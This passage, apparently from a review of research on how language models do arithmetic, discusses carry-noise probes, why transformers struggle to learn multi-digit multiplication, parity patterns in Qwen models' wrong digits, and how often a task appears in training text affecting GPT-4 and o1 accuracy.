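Wen and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read the column total and the carry from the model's internal state, and calculated each digit from the two. This gave the right digit 86.7% of the time. Replacing the carry they had read with the true one raised the figure to 96.0%, while replacing the column total raised it only to 90.5%. This is good evidence that the carry is the less reliable of the two, although some errors had other causes.

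They then pushed the internal state toward a higher or lower carry. In their examples, a small push changed the digit when $\Phi$ was near 2, but it took a larger push when $\Phi$ was 1.62 or 2.36. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they intervened in the last layer, just before the model chooses a digit. Pushing the state toward states that produce a 5 makes a 5 more likely whether or not the model represents a carry potential.

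The estimated noise, $\sigma$, rose from 0.12 for sums of four numbers to 0.25 for sums of five. At 0.25, the formula predicts a wrong carry about 5% of the time even when $\Phi$ is exactly halfway between two whole numbers.

### The middle digits of a product

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training a small transformer, the type of network that language models use, to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out the steps. Ordinary training on questions and answers produced less than 1% accuracy, even when the network had six times as many layers.

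The same small network reached 100% accuracy with implicit chain of thought. The training examples at first include the intermediate steps, such as 12 × 34 = 48 + 360 = 408. The researchers then remove the steps a few tokens at a time, until only the question and answer remain. The network was therefore capable of multiplying four-digit numbers, but ordinary training did not find the right weights.

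Bai and colleagues checked which digits of the product the ordinary network had learned. They wrote the numbers starting with the units digit. The network quickly learned the units, the tens and the most significant digit, and later the hundreds, but never the four digits in between. The thousands digit depends on 10 of the 16 products of single digits, and the next digits depend on even more.

The successful network handled this by combining pairs of digits while processing earlier tokens, storing the intermediate results there, and retrieving what it needed for each digit of the answer. The ordinary network had not learned these connections between distant tokens, known as long-range dependencies. Its training stalled in a state that small changes to the weights could not improve.

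To fix this, Bai and colleagues also trained the network to predict the running sum at each digit (the total of that column, including the carry). The network then learned to multiply without seeing written steps. The fix was designed specifically for multiplication, so it does not show how to help a network find missing connections in general.

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the difficulty comes from how the network receives and processes the numbers, and that multiplication itself does not require long-range connections. Wei arranged the products of all pairs of binary digits in a grid and trained a tiny network with 321 weights to update each cell from its neighbours. The network trained on numbers of up to 6 binary digits and made no mistakes when tested on numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits.

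This supports Wei's point, but the grid already contains the products of the digits, so the network only has to add them up and carry. The network also repeats its update more times for longer numbers. Five other networks, including transformers, failed with the same grid. A chatbot receives the two numbers as a line of text, so the long-range dependencies that Bai and colleagues describe are still an obstacle for it.

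### Wrong digits with the right parity

If multiplication errors also came from noise near a carry, they would cluster in the same way. *Close enough?* tested this in October 2026 with 16,991 products of numbers with one to four digits. For products of two-digit numbers, the carry-noise formula predicted Qwen3.5-2B's errors less well than a constant error rate. One possible reason is that carries are much larger in multiplication. In 99 × 99, the tens column carries 17, while a sum of three numbers never carries more than 2.

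The errors had a different pattern. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, which happened 3,542 times, the wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one 92.7% of the time. That is, it was odd if the correct digit was odd and even if it was even. Random guessing would give about 44%, because four of the nine possible wrong digits have the right parity. Other model families did not show this:

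| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Products correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

One explanation is that Qwen3.5-2B represents whether a digit is odd or even separately from the exact digit, much like the circle that repeats every 2 in the helix. The study looked only at answers, so nobody has checked this inside the model. Llama and Gemma may lack the pattern because they represent digits differently, or because they were wrong so often that many of their answers were close to guesses.

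In the two highest columns, 64% and 85% of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits were off by one, so noise in the carries may still matter there. These columns had fewer examples, however.

### Common answers and rare ones

Training may also explain why a model handles some calculations better than others that are equally hard. McCoy, Yao and colleagues argue in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that models trained to predict text will do better on tasks and answers that are common in text. They tested GPT-4 on two formulas that each take one multiplication and one addition. It did better at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31, which has no common use.

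The probability of the answer also affected accuracy. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. A program that shifts each letter back by a fixed number of places would do equally well on both.

This explanation is compatible with the findings about rules and features, since we would expect training to strengthen the ones that common text requires most often. But McCoy and colleagues studied only the models' answers, so their results do not show which internal process causes the difference.

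In 2024, the same group repeated the tests on OpenAI's reasoning model o1. o1 did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But it was still more accurate, and used fewer reasoning tokens, when the task or the answer was common.
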